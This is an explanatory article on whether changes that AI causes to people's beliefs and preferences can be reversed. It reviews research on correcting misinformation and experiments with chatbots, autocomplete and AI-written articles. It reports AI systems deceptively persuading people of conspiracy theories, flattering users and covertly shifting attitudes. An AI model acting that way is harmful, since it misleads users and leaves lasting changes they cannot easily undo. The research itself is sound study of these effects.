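# Irreversible changes to human beliefs and preferences caused by AI

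## What it means for a change of mind to be irreversible

A change to someone's beliefs or preferences caused by AI is irreversible when using an AI system has changed what they think is true, or what they want, and nobody can later undo the change with the means available. These systems include chatbots, which answer questions, argue and keep people company, and recommender systems, which pick the next video or post. The subject is studied by psychologists who work on false information, computer scientists who work on how people use AI, and philosophers who ask whether it matters that a change cannot be undone, but they do not all mean the same thing by "irreversible" or by a change of mind.

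### Beliefs, attitudes, preferences and habits

A belief is what a person takes to be true, and it can be checked against facts. An attitude is how far a person is for or against something, and researchers usually measure it on a rating scale. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which an AI changed both. The researchers asked 304 American adults to judge statements on a slider from 0 to 100, showed them an AI-written response and let them move the slider again. On factual statements, where the AI was always right, the share of judgements on its side rose 16.7 percentage points, from 63.3% to 80.0%. On statements of opinion, where the AI took the participant's side half the time, the share rose by a similar 15.2 points, from 50.0% to 65.2%. These gains reflect only judgements that crossed the midpoint of the slider. A person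 who moves from 90 to 60 has lost most of her conviction without crossing it, so Wu and colleagues measured such shifts separately.

A preference is what a person wants or ranks higher. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner. After five minutes of text chat, people who had talked to the AI were more willing to choose an AI next time, even those who had wanted a human. In a 28-day study of 981 participants, conducted with OpenAI, daily conversations also shifted preferences away from people and towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

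A habit is behaviour that a familiar situation triggers and that past repetition makes more likely. Someone who opens a chatbot whenever she gets stuck on a paragraph has a habit, whatever she thinks of chatbots. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) cites observational evidence that after doctors had routinely used AI assistance in colonoscopies, they found fewer adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) when they worked without it. The doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for the machine's prompt, or their skills may have declined, but we can't tell which from an observational study of detection rates.

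### Why facts correct a belief and not a preference

Philosophers explain the difference between beliefs and desires by "direction of fit", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) describes. A belief is supposed to match the world, so a mismatch counts against the belief. The world is supposed to match a desire, so a mismatch shows only that the person hasn't got what she wants. For example, the fact that the 2016 Olympics took place in Rio is a reason to stop believing they took place in Madrid, but no fact of that sort can falsify somebody's preference for confiding in a chatbot rather than in her sister.

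Many preferences rest on beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and who may well abandon the preference if she stops believing it. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model of such changes, every way the world could turn out has a fixed worth to the person, and the value of an option is the average of those worths, weighted by how probable she thinks each outcome is. New information changes only the weights, so if she goes back to her old information, her old preference returns. But if she grows tired of one brand of mustard and starts to like another better, the worths themselves have changed, and going back to her old information would not restore the old preference.

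The preferences that Shi and colleagues studied seem to depend partly on beliefs about the AI and partly on enjoyment of it. Before any chat, participants on average expected an AI to be less judgemental and more confidential than a human, and a human to give more emotional support. Their expectations about support and judgement best predicted whom they chose. If a woman now prefers the AI because she thinks her conversations stay private, a news report about leaked chat logs might well undo the preference. If she has simply come to enjoy talking to it, the report would make her more careful about what she types, but she would still enjoy it.

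Some philosophers think facts can change even basic preferences, because they see preferences as a kind of belief. Others point to preferences about preferences, such as a smoker's wish that he did not want to smoke. That wish gives him a reason to seek a remedy, but doesn't by itself stop him wanting to smoke. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction and fashion involve no change in underlying tastes, only in information, prices and incomes. If they were right, the mustard case would be much rarer than it looks. According to the encyclopedia entry, belief-based models probably can't cover every case, since they work only under fairly strict conditions.

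Whether a change can be reversed also depends on the kind of preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. A practical goal is a means to something else, so it should be the easiest of these to change with facts. They also review evidence that asking about a preference helps to form it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Researchers testing whether a preference has reverted must therefore ask the same question in the same words each time, or they may mistake an effect of the wording for a change in the preference.

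### Three ways back

Fading means that an effect shrinks over time without anyone trying to undo it. Correction is information given to people after exposure that is meant to undo the effect. It can be a rebuttal or a debrief, in which experimenters tell participants that the study misled or influenced them, and how. Withdrawal means removing the AI system or feature that caused the change.

Correction works better for false beliefs than for tastes, because a taste may involve no claim to correct. Even after a claim is retracted, people may continue to reason from it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Withdrawing the AI helps most when continued use keeps renewing the change, as it may with a habit, but it doesn't contradict anything the person already believes.

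A change can be temporary without anyone being able to decide when it ends. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, uses the common cold as an example of this to separate two meanings of "reversible". A change of mind that fades is like a cold, whereas correction and withdrawal, when they work, let somebody choose when the change ends. Pugh's own subject is deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that doctors can later switch off. Its supporters call it reversible for that reason, and many of its effects do stop with the current. But among patients with movement disorders who had received stimulation for more than four and a half years, researchers saw some of the benefit persist after the switch-off. Researchers saw no similar effect in an earlier study of patients with only six months of stimulation. Results about electrodes don't establish anything about chatbots, but these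 suggest that effects may persist after a device is switched off, and that a short trial can miss this.

A person who does worse once the AI is taken away may only be missing a useful tool, as an accountant without a spreadsheet would be. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that a drop in performance after removal is not, by itself, evidence that the tool changed the person. To show that it did, researchers need to compare people who lost the tool with people who never had it.

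Sometimes a change persists after its cause is gone. This is called hysteresis, and it is common in everyday life. For example, a commuter might find another way to the office when roadworks close her usual street for two months, then keep driving the new way after the street reopens. Getting her to switch back might take a traffic jam on the new route, or a colleague who mentions that the old one is five minutes faster. Hysteresis is weaker than irreversibility because the change can still be undone, but undoing it takes more than removing the cause. It is also easy to confuse with slow fading, in which the change wears off on its own, because in either case the commuter would still be taking the new route the morning after the street reopened.

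### Lasting, resistant and irreversible

Environmental scientists have argued over the word "irreversible" for longer than AI researchers have. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 articles that relied on one of the two concepts and found that about three quarters never defined it. Some authors meant that no return is possible at all, as with an extinct species, while others meant that no return is possible on a timescale that people care about. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the second meaning, and calls a change irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. For a change of mind, natural recovery corresponds to the change fading on its own, so this definition leaves out anything that people might do to help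 reverse it.

A change of mind can be lasting, resistant to a particular remedy, or irreversible, and these are different claims. A change is lasting if it persists for a stated time, such as two months, though it may have lasted only because nobody tried to undo it. A change resists a particular remedy if someone tried that remedy and it failed. For example, a new political attitude might survive a debrief but vanish once the person stops using the app. A change is irreversible, without qualification, only if no available remedy can undo it without unacceptable expense, effort or harm.

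Whether a change counts as irreversible depends heavily on how much effort to undo it is "acceptable". Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, and also if something can be done but "it is not enough". If twenty hours with a patient counsellor would talk a man out of a belief he picked up from a chatbot in ten minutes, his family may find that effort acceptable. But there aren't enough counsellors to do the same for a million people with that belief, so the same change can be reversible in one man and irreversible in a population. Deciding how much effort is acceptable is partly a value judgement, which fits the finding of Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, that some uses of the word are purely descriptive and others are partly evaluative.

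Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time flows. Someone who believed a falsehood for a year will always have believed it for that year, and may have voted based on it. This sense of the word is too strong to be useful. Pugh sets aside such facts about the past and asks only whether the present state can change in the future.

A change of mind that is hard to undo is not necessarily harmful, since learning a truth can also be hard to undo. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a personalised AI dialogue corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. Two months later, those people's beliefs were still more accurate than those of people who had had a neutral chat with an AI. Whether it is wrong to influence people in ways they cannot easily reverse is a separate moral question.

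### Why no study can show "never"

The claim that a change can never be reversed covers every future date and every remedy anyone might think of. A study tests only a few remedies over a few days or months, so it can show only that those remedies failed during that time. Often the period is very short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that after brief use of an AI, people did worse on their own and were less persistent. The researchers tested them immediately after removing the AI, and say nobody knows whether the impairment lasts for hours or days. Wu and colleagues likewise took their second measurement immediately after the AI's response.

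Pugh grants that without long-term data, nobody can be certain whether brain stimulation is reversible over long periods. A remedy that works shows that the change was reversible in the people it worked on, but when remedies fail, an untried one might still work.

### How much of the change remains

Most remedies neither fail nor succeed outright, so researchers need a measure of what is left. The remaining share is the part of an effect that survives fading, correction or withdrawal, measured against people who were never exposed. For correction:

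remaining share = (corrected group − never-exposed group) ÷ (exposed, uncorrected group − never-exposed group)

In an invented example, researchers ask three groups how likely a claim is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer is 50 among people who never saw the AI's argument, 64 among people who read it, and 54 among people who read it and then got a correction. The argument raised the average by 14 points, and 4 of those points remain after the correction, so the remaining share is 4/14, or 29%. For withdrawal, researchers replace the corrected group with a group that lost access to the AI. For fading, they compare the exposed and never-exposed groups again weeks later and divide the later gap by the original one.

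The share is unreliable when the initial change is small. If the argument had moved people by only 2 points and 1 remained, the share would be 50%, but a single point could easily be chance. The share is also an average, so it doesn't show how much each person kept. In the example, everyone may have kept 4 points, or two people in seven may have kept all 14 while the rest went back completely, and a company or a doctor would want to know which. The share can also rise above 100% if the correction backfires, or drop below zero if it overshoots.

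A never-exposed group is a better baseline than each person's own earlier score, because people who were never exposed to the AI change too. Suppose that all three groups scored 46 before the experiment, and that something in the news then raised everyone's score by 4 points. Measured against their earlier score, the corrected people seem to have kept 8 points out of 18, or 44%, but half of those 8 points came from the news. Now suppose instead that everyone started at 54 and the news lowered their scores by 4 points. The correction seems to have worked completely, because the corrected people are back where they began, but they are still 4 points above where they would have been without the AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues argue that a simple before-and-after comparison usually cannot isolate what the AI did, because practice, time and experience change the comparison group as well. Some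 climate modellers have reached the same view. In a study that Buhr and colleagues cite, a change counts as reversed when the climate returns to within the normal variation of a simulated world that never overshot its carbon limit, rather than to its own earlier state.

The experiment by Wu and colleagues had no group that gave a second rating without seeing an AI response, so it is unknown how much of the movement towards the AI's position came from people reconsidering on their own. In 19.3% of cases people moved away from the AI's position, partly because they had misread it, which shows that ratings can change for reasons other than persuasion.

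The choice of comparison group affects what a study can show. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or were in a group without any AI. Compared with neutral AI, flattering AI narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. That figure leaves out any effect the two kinds of AI had in common. The shift held for all three weeks, but the conversations were still going on, so it is little evidence of what would remain once they stopped.

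As more people use chatbots, it gets harder to find people outside the laboratory who have never been exposed to them. Researchers then have to compare heavier use with lighter use, and the remaining share measures only how much of the difference between the two is left.

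## What psychology found about retracting false information

Psychologists have long measured how much a false claim still influences people after someone retracts it. Many have used the same story, about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced it in 1988, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan made it the field's standard experiment in a series of studies, the best known published in 1994.

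### The warehouse fire

Participants read the story as a series of short messages. An alarm call comes in, and the fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. A police investigator reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Other messages describe thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. The investigator then corrects the earlier report, saying that the closet was empty before the fire.

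Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a booklet of 13 such messages and told them not to turn back. Some students read the correction near the end, and others straight after the claim about the paint. A comparison group never read the claim, because their booklet described the closet as empty from the start. The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the story, and ten asked for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions. The last two asked whether the students had noticed any corrections or contradictions.

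Students who had never read the claim about carelessly stored paint and gas made an average of 1.3 inferences that relied on it, as counted by a coder who didn't know which group each student was in. Those who had read the late correction made 3.5, and those who had read the immediate one made 4.0. This is called the continued influence effect. Forgetting the correction can't explain it, because all of the late group and 91% of the immediate group remembered the correction, and the pattern was the same when Johnson and Seifert left out the few who didn't.

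That experiment couldn't show how much the correction helped, because everyone who read the claim also read a correction. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) added a group that read the claim but no correction. These students made an average of 3.88 inferences from paint and gas, compared with 3.40 for corrected students and 1.13 for students who had read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Subtracting 1.13 from the other two averages gives a remaining share of 2.27 ÷ 2.75, or 83%, though this is a rough figure because the three groups had only 61 students in total.

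When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of students across the three groups named the paint and gas, even though one group had read the claim about the closet without a correction. A direct question would have missed most of the claim's influence. This matters for testing whether someone has dropped a belief, because the obvious test is to ask them.

Correction worked better in a later online replication of the warehouse study with 78 Americans, reported by Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. The correction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas, and the data were about 29 times more likely if it had an effect than if it had none. The replication had no group that never saw the false claim, so it can't show how much of the claim's influence remained after the correction.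 Connor Desai and Reimers also report that, across the literature, people who receive a correction usually refer to the false claim more than people who never saw it, and either less than people who receive no correction or about as much.

### How much remains on average

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples totaling 6,878 people. Reviewers express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary within a group, so they can combine experiments that used different questions. False claims moved people by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Corrections had an effect of 1.14 to 1.33, and the false claims still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 after correction.

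These figures don't establish what share of the initial effect remains after a correction. Dividing what persisted by the initial effect gives about a third, but subtracting the correction from the initial effect leaves more than half. The two calculations would agree in a single experiment, but here they probably disagree because the averages come from different experiments.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and also concluded that corrections don't entirely remove the effect of a false claim. But they estimated the remaining effect at a correlation of only −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The two reviews' estimates differ by a factor of at least seven.

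Such averages can easily mislead, as a dispute about science misinformation shows. In 2023 Chan and Albarracin reported that attempts to debunk false claims about science were unsuccessful on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, attributed this result to averaging two different quantities together. How far corrections moved people back was counted as positive, and how much of the false belief persisted was counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Counting the five pounds lost as positive and the five not lost as negative gives an average of zero, even though the diet partly worked. When Simmons separated the two quantities, he found that corrections moved beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations and that 0.39 standard deviations of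 false belief persisted.

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, respond that they meant to compare what corrections achieve with how much of the misinformation's effect remains, and never claimed that corrections do nothing. They add that only 28% of the experiments measured both, so the share that remains can't be calculated for most of this literature. They also found signs of publication bias in both directions. Researchers who study correction seem to leave failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence seem to leave out cases where little persisted.

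Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the studies behind them differ so much. It is much safer to cite the direction of the effect than its size. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) also concludes from the meta-analyses that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them.

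### Why people reason from a claim they know is false

One explanation is that a correction removes a cause without replacing it. As people read about the fire, they build a mental model of it in which the gas cylinders explain the explosions and the paint explains the oily smoke. When they learn that the closet was empty, they still need a cause for the explosions, so they keep using the only one they have. A rival explanation is that people store both the claim and the correction, but a question about the explosions brings only the claim about gas cylinders to mind, and they fail to suppress it.

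The first evidence for the gap comes from the students who read about the shop across the street. About 80% of them could remember that it sold paint and gas, but they hardly ever used this to explain the fire. Remembering the paint and gas was therefore not enough. It seems to matter whether the claim explains something in the story. In a second experiment, with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert tried filling the gap. Besides learning that the closet was empty, some students learned that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson.

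| What students read | Inferences from paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Claim, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Claim, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The plain correction did almost nothing. Measured against the students who read only about arson, it left 92% of the false claim's effect, while the correction with an alternative cause left 23%. The 92% is probably a little too high, since the signs of arson would have steered the comparison group away from paint and gas. An alternative cause helps because it can explain the same facts. Gasoline accounts for a fierce fire, so a reader can give up the paint and still have a coherent account. But the students given an alternative cause still mentioned the paint and gas almost as often as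 the uncorrected ones did, so they remembered the old claim even though they had a new explanation.

In the replication by Connor Desai and Reimers, a correction that gave an alternative cause worked no better than a plain one. The data slightly favoured no difference, but the test was weak, with 21 and 25 people in the two groups. The general advice to offer another explanation when correcting a claim has wider support. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) distinguishes retractions, which only state that a claim is wrong, from refutations, which also offer another explanation, and cites evidence that refutations work better.

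Evidence on recall is harder to interpret. In 2017 Ecker and colleagues found that corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim. If false claims persisted only because they were familiar, repeating them should have made the corrections work worse. Wong, Yu and colleagues adapted that experiment in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), tracking the eye movements of 74 students. The students put more effort into reading passages that corrected the cause of an event, and read faster when the correction reminded them of the original claim. A likely reason is that presenting the two accounts together makes the conflict easier to notice and resolve. That fits the idea that people fail to build the correction into their model of the event.

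If so, people with more working memory should do better, since they can hold both accounts in mind at once. Wong and colleagues note that some studies find this and others don't. Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, found in two experiments that people who scored higher on a test of deductive reasoning changed their attitudes more after a correction, whereas enjoying hard thinking made no significant difference. They also cite recordings of brain activity which suggest that people both retain a strong memory of the false claim and then fail to connect the correction to it. The two explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly right.

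Two theories of why people keep relying on retracted claims, one based on memory and the other on mental models, both predict that a fuller, more noticeable correction should work better. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) found little support for this prediction. It tested 365 people, adding to some corrections that the false claim had been a lie or an honest mistake. All the corrections helped, but those that explained where the error came from worked no better than the plain one.

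Some of the continued influence in these experiments may be reasonable. The same investigator first says there was paint in the closet and then says there wasn't, and a reader has no particular reason to trust the later message more. The story also still contains oily smoke and explosions, which are what one would expect from burning paint and gas cylinders, so a careful reader might still suspect the paint. For this sort of reason, Connor Desai and Reimers rewrote the background details so they didn't favor any one cause, but the earlier experiments didn't do this. In those experiments, the share of people still influenced after the retraction may partly reflect reasonable doubt.

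### How corrections fade

People have to remember a correction for it to keep working, so its effect can fade too. In 2017 Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky told people that some common myths were false and that some other statements were true, then tested them again up to three weeks later. Belief in the myths gradually rose again, and people over 65 retained the corrections less well than younger people. More detailed explanations had longer-lasting effects. Over one week, confirming a true statement also had a more lasting effect than correcting a myth. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) take this as a sign that familiarity still plays some part in why people continue to believe myths.

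Other corrections have had more lasting effects. Porter and Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and reported in 2021 that most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

If people forget the correction faster than they forget the false claim, the share of the claim's effect that remains will grow with time, and a test taken ten minutes after the correction will overstate how well it works. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections also work less well when they come some time after the false claim, or when people have encountered the claim repeatedly in the meantime.

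### Attitudes that outlast the belief

People who accept a correction may still think less of the person the false claim was about, an effect the political scientist Emily Thorson called a "belief echo" in 2016. In her experiments, people read a damaging claim about a politician, followed immediately by a correction. They accepted that the claim was false, but still rated the politician lower than people who had never read it did. One reason may be that they treat the accusation itself as evidence that the politician may have done other things wrong.

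van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID-19*, tested whether praise leaves an echo too. In their first study 403 people rated a fictional German hospital on a scale from −5 to 5, read that it had either the best COVID-19 recovery rate in Western Europe or the worst death rate, and rated it again. Half of them first read a correction. After corrected bad news, people's general impression of the hospital was 0.47 points lower than at the start. After corrected good news it was also lower, by 0.53 points. The researchers conclude that negative claims are harder to neutralise than positive ones, and that correcting praise can overshoot. A second study gave similar results.

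Impressions fell by about half a point whether the false news was good or bad, which could also happen if people simply rated the hospital lower the second time, or if any hospital in a retracted news story looks slightly suspect. The study had no group that rated the hospital twice and read nothing in between, which would have settled the question. The correction also didn't fully change what people believed. On a scale from −5 (certainly not true) to 5 (certainly true), corrected readers put the article at −0.18 and uncorrected readers at 0.28. Some of the lowered attitudes may therefore rest on leftover belief, which would make them a less pure case than Thorson's.

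### Beliefs about oneself after a debrief

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard found in 1975 that false impressions can survive a debrief, which experimenters who deceive people tend to assume will correct them. They asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and told them that they had done very well or very badly. The experimenters later explained that this feedback was invented and had nothing to do with how anyone had performed. Participants who had been told that they succeeded still rated their ability at the task higher than those who had been told that they failed. Observers who had watched both the feedback and the debrief also kept their false impressions.

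This is called belief perseverance. The gap explanation fits it fairly well, because a person who is told that she is good at spotting fake suicide notes can quickly think of reasons why (she reads a lot of novels, say), and she still has those reasons after the score is retracted. The false self-impressions mostly disappeared when the experimenters gave a fuller debrief that also described belief perseverance and warned that first impressions tend to survive in this way. Researchers who use AI to mislead or persuade people in experiments have the same duty to undo the effects, and can't assume that a standard debrief does so.

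### The backfire effect

For some years, researchers worried that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that American conservatives who read a correction saying Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe it had them.

The backfire effect has not held up as a general rule. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, choosing topics on which backfire seemed likely. They saw it only on the Iraq question, and the effect disappeared when they asked that question in simpler words.

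Another version of the idea is that repeating a myth in order to deny it might make the myth feel truer later, because it has become more familiar. Much of the worry came from an experiment in which people who read a "myths versus facts" text about vaccines had less favourable attitudes to vaccination half an hour later. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that this widely cited experiment was never published, and that recent studies have not consistently produced the effect. In their own first experiment, 588 Americans read a misleading article about climate change and then a correction that put the myth first, put the fact first or left the myth out. Overall beliefs about climate change were about the same in all three groups. People who saw the myth first gave lower estimates of how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming (77% on average, against 88% or 89%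 in the other groups), but only one question measured this.

Fear that a correction will backfire is a poor reason not to correct someone, because when corrections fail, it is usually by having too little effect.

### From short stories to conversations

Participants in the warehouse experiments have no stake in the event, which is fictional. The false claim appears once, and the test usually comes within the hour. False beliefs about the real world are harder to correct. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 results and found a correlation of 0.48 between corrections and belief when researchers had made up the false claim, but only 0.14 when it came from the real world. This gap suggests that the warehouse studies may be better evidence of why corrections fall short than of how far short they would fall with a belief somebody has held for a year.

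A chatbot, unlike a booklet, can answer a reader's doubts and ask her what she thinks, and these differences could matter even more. Chan and colleagues found that false claims persisted more strongly, and corrections worked less well, when people had come up with their own reasons to support the claim. A chatbot may prompt someone to come up with such reasons when it asks why a theory appeals to him.

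Discussion can also make corrections more effective. Chen, Zhong and Li (2024), in *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, had 48 students read news stories, some with corrections, and then recall them either alone or in groups of three. Those who had discussed the stories relied less on the retracted claims, and 92% of them later remembered the correction, compared with 73% of those who had worked alone. But the students were helping one another remember a text, and nobody was arguing for the false version. Only experiments in which an AI makes the false claim, some using deepfakes and others chatbots, can test whether corrections work as well against a source that argues back.

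The warehouse design also needs a false statement to retract, so it can't be used to study a change of taste.

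## Experiments that correct what an AI told people

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, talk people into a false belief and then try to talk them out of it in the same sitting.

### Into a conspiracy theory and out again

The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. They kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so nobody started out as a firm believer or sceptic. Each person then had a text chat with GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Study 1, with 1,092 people, used a version without safeguards that was allowed to lie and invent evidence. Study 2, with 814 people, used the standard version, which argued for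 the theory just as readily.

People who had heard the case for the theory rated the theory a second time and then got a correction. They read a notice that the AI may have given them false information and answered a few questions to check that they had understood this. They then began a second chat, with an AI that had the full transcript of the first one and instructions to rebut every false claim in it in detail. Afterward, they rated the theory a third time.

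| Change from starting belief, in points | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After the AI argued for the theory | +13.7 | +11.9 |
| Same people, after the correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After the AI argued against the theory from the start | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The rows come from slightly different statistical models, so subtracting one row from another gives an approximate result. Costello and colleagues estimate that the correction caused a drop of 17.7 points in Study 1 and 14.6 in Study 2.

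The paper concludes that the effects of the false arguments are "reversible", and the figures support this if it means getting people back to their starting belief. Neither study had a group that never talked to an AI. If people in such a group would have kept their starting belief, the share of the effect remaining after the correction is −43% in Study 1 and −27% in Study 2, which means the correction moved people past where they started.

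But the correction also gave people new evidence against the theory, and such evidence lowers belief in people who were never misled. Among people who heard the case against the theory without first hearing the case for it, belief fell by 12.1 points in Study 1 and 12.9 points in Study 2. The people whom the AI first misled and then corrected ended up 6.3 and 9.7 points higher than this group. On this comparison, some effect of the false arguments may have survived the correction.

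The comparison isn't clean, because the two groups had different conversations. The correcting AI had to address whatever the first AI had claimed, such as barium in air samples, and might never have reached the reasons the person half-believed the theory to begin with. People may also have trusted the second AI less because they had just learned that the first one had deceived them. Either of these could keep belief higher even if the false claims no longer had any effect. Other features of the design push reported belief down. For example, someone who has just answered questions confirming that an AI told her falsehoods has a strong hint that she should give a low rating. A group that read the same rebuttals without first hearing the false claims would have shown how much of the 6.3 or 9.7 points is a remaining effect of having been misled.

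The final rating also came soon after the correction. Study 1 took 26 minutes on average, so people acquired the belief, lost it and gave their last answer within about half an hour. Costello and colleagues report no later measurement. The correction may have faded later, as corrections of myths often do.

The correction may also have left some effects of the first chat in place. When the AI argued for one conspiracy theory, it raised people's belief in others the chat never mentioned. It also raised their trust in AI by about half a point on a 7-point scale, more than when it argued against the theory. After the correction, people re-rated only the theory they had discussed, so we don't know whether the other changes went away. The averages also don't show what happened to the people whose beliefs had changed most, such as one participant whose confidence that the government controls people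 with "chemtrails" rose from 49 to 99.

Finally, much of what the AI said in favour of the theories was true. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 13.4 points in Study 1 and 9.7 in Study 2, because accurate facts can mislead when they are carefully chosen and lack context. A correction to such a conversation would have fewer false claims to rebut and would have to supply the missing context instead.

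### A tool that finishes people's sentences

An AI can also influence people without arguing with them. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), 2,582 people wrote short essays on political questions, some with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. Most of the details here come from *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* by Dolan (2026), who interviewed Williams-Ceci.

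In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. One group wrote unaided. A second group saw AI suggestions of about 24 words each, all favourable to testing, and could accept each one by pressing tab. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. Those who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people shown suggestions never accepted any, but their attitudes also shifted.

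In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured their attitudes weeks earlier, so they could track how far each person moved. They warned some participants about the tool's bias before the writing began and debriefed others right afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debrief reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warning to help because similar measures work against misinformation. She also said, more cautiously, that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" its influence, so the experiment may have missed a small benefit.

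Most people who saw the biased suggestions thought them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the tool had influenced them. This may partly explain why the debrief failed. Suppose a woman has just written an essay in favour of fracking and then learns that the software was biased towards that view. She can accept this and still think the essay states her own opinion, since she typed it and agreed with it. The debrief gives her no way to work out what she would have written without the tool, and no argument against fracking.

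### A notice, a rebuttal, or both

The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one correction worked and the other didn't. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested both notices and a rebuttal against the same kind of material. Participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone, and then said how much they agreed with seven statements on the subject. Their answers probably reflect both beliefs about how the economy works and attitudes towards the policy.

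The first experiment had 603 participants. Some saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes after they read the article. Others read a passage before the article explaining why AI-written text can be biased or invented. The passage lowered people's trust in AI, but neither the passage nor the disclaimer significantly reduced the article's influence. The researchers suspect this is because readers knew too little economics to spot the flaws in the article's arguments.

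The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article full of invented experts and statistics. This time, some people read a short debunking afterwards, which set out the main criticisms of trickle-down economics and said that fact-checkers had found the article's arguments misleading. Others got the warning about AI beforehand, and some got both.

The published test results allow a rough estimate of how much of the misleading article's effect remained after debunking. When groups are nearly equal in size, the gap between two averages is proportional to the square root of its F statistic. The second experiment compared two groups of readers with people who never saw the article. F was 37.51 for uncorrected readers and 12.05 for readers who received the debunking. The square roots are 6.12 and 3.47, and dividing the second by the first gives a remaining share of 57%.

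| Remedy | Remaining share |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer after the article (first experiment) | 90% |
| Warning about AI before the article (first experiment) | 89% |
| Warning about AI before the article (second experiment) | 70% |
| Debunking after the article (second experiment) | 57% |
| Warning and debunking together (second experiment) | 24% |

The difference between 57% and 70% could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that a rebuttal works better than a warning. Combining the two worked significantly better than either alone. Spearing and colleagues say the combination eliminated the article's influence, because the remaining 24% was not significantly different from zero. This is slightly generous, since the data favoured "no influence left" over "some influence left" by only about two to one.

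The warning did little by itself but seems to have helped when a rebuttal followed. Perhaps readers who already suspect the source need only a few specific objections to give up the argument, but without any they have nothing to replace it with.

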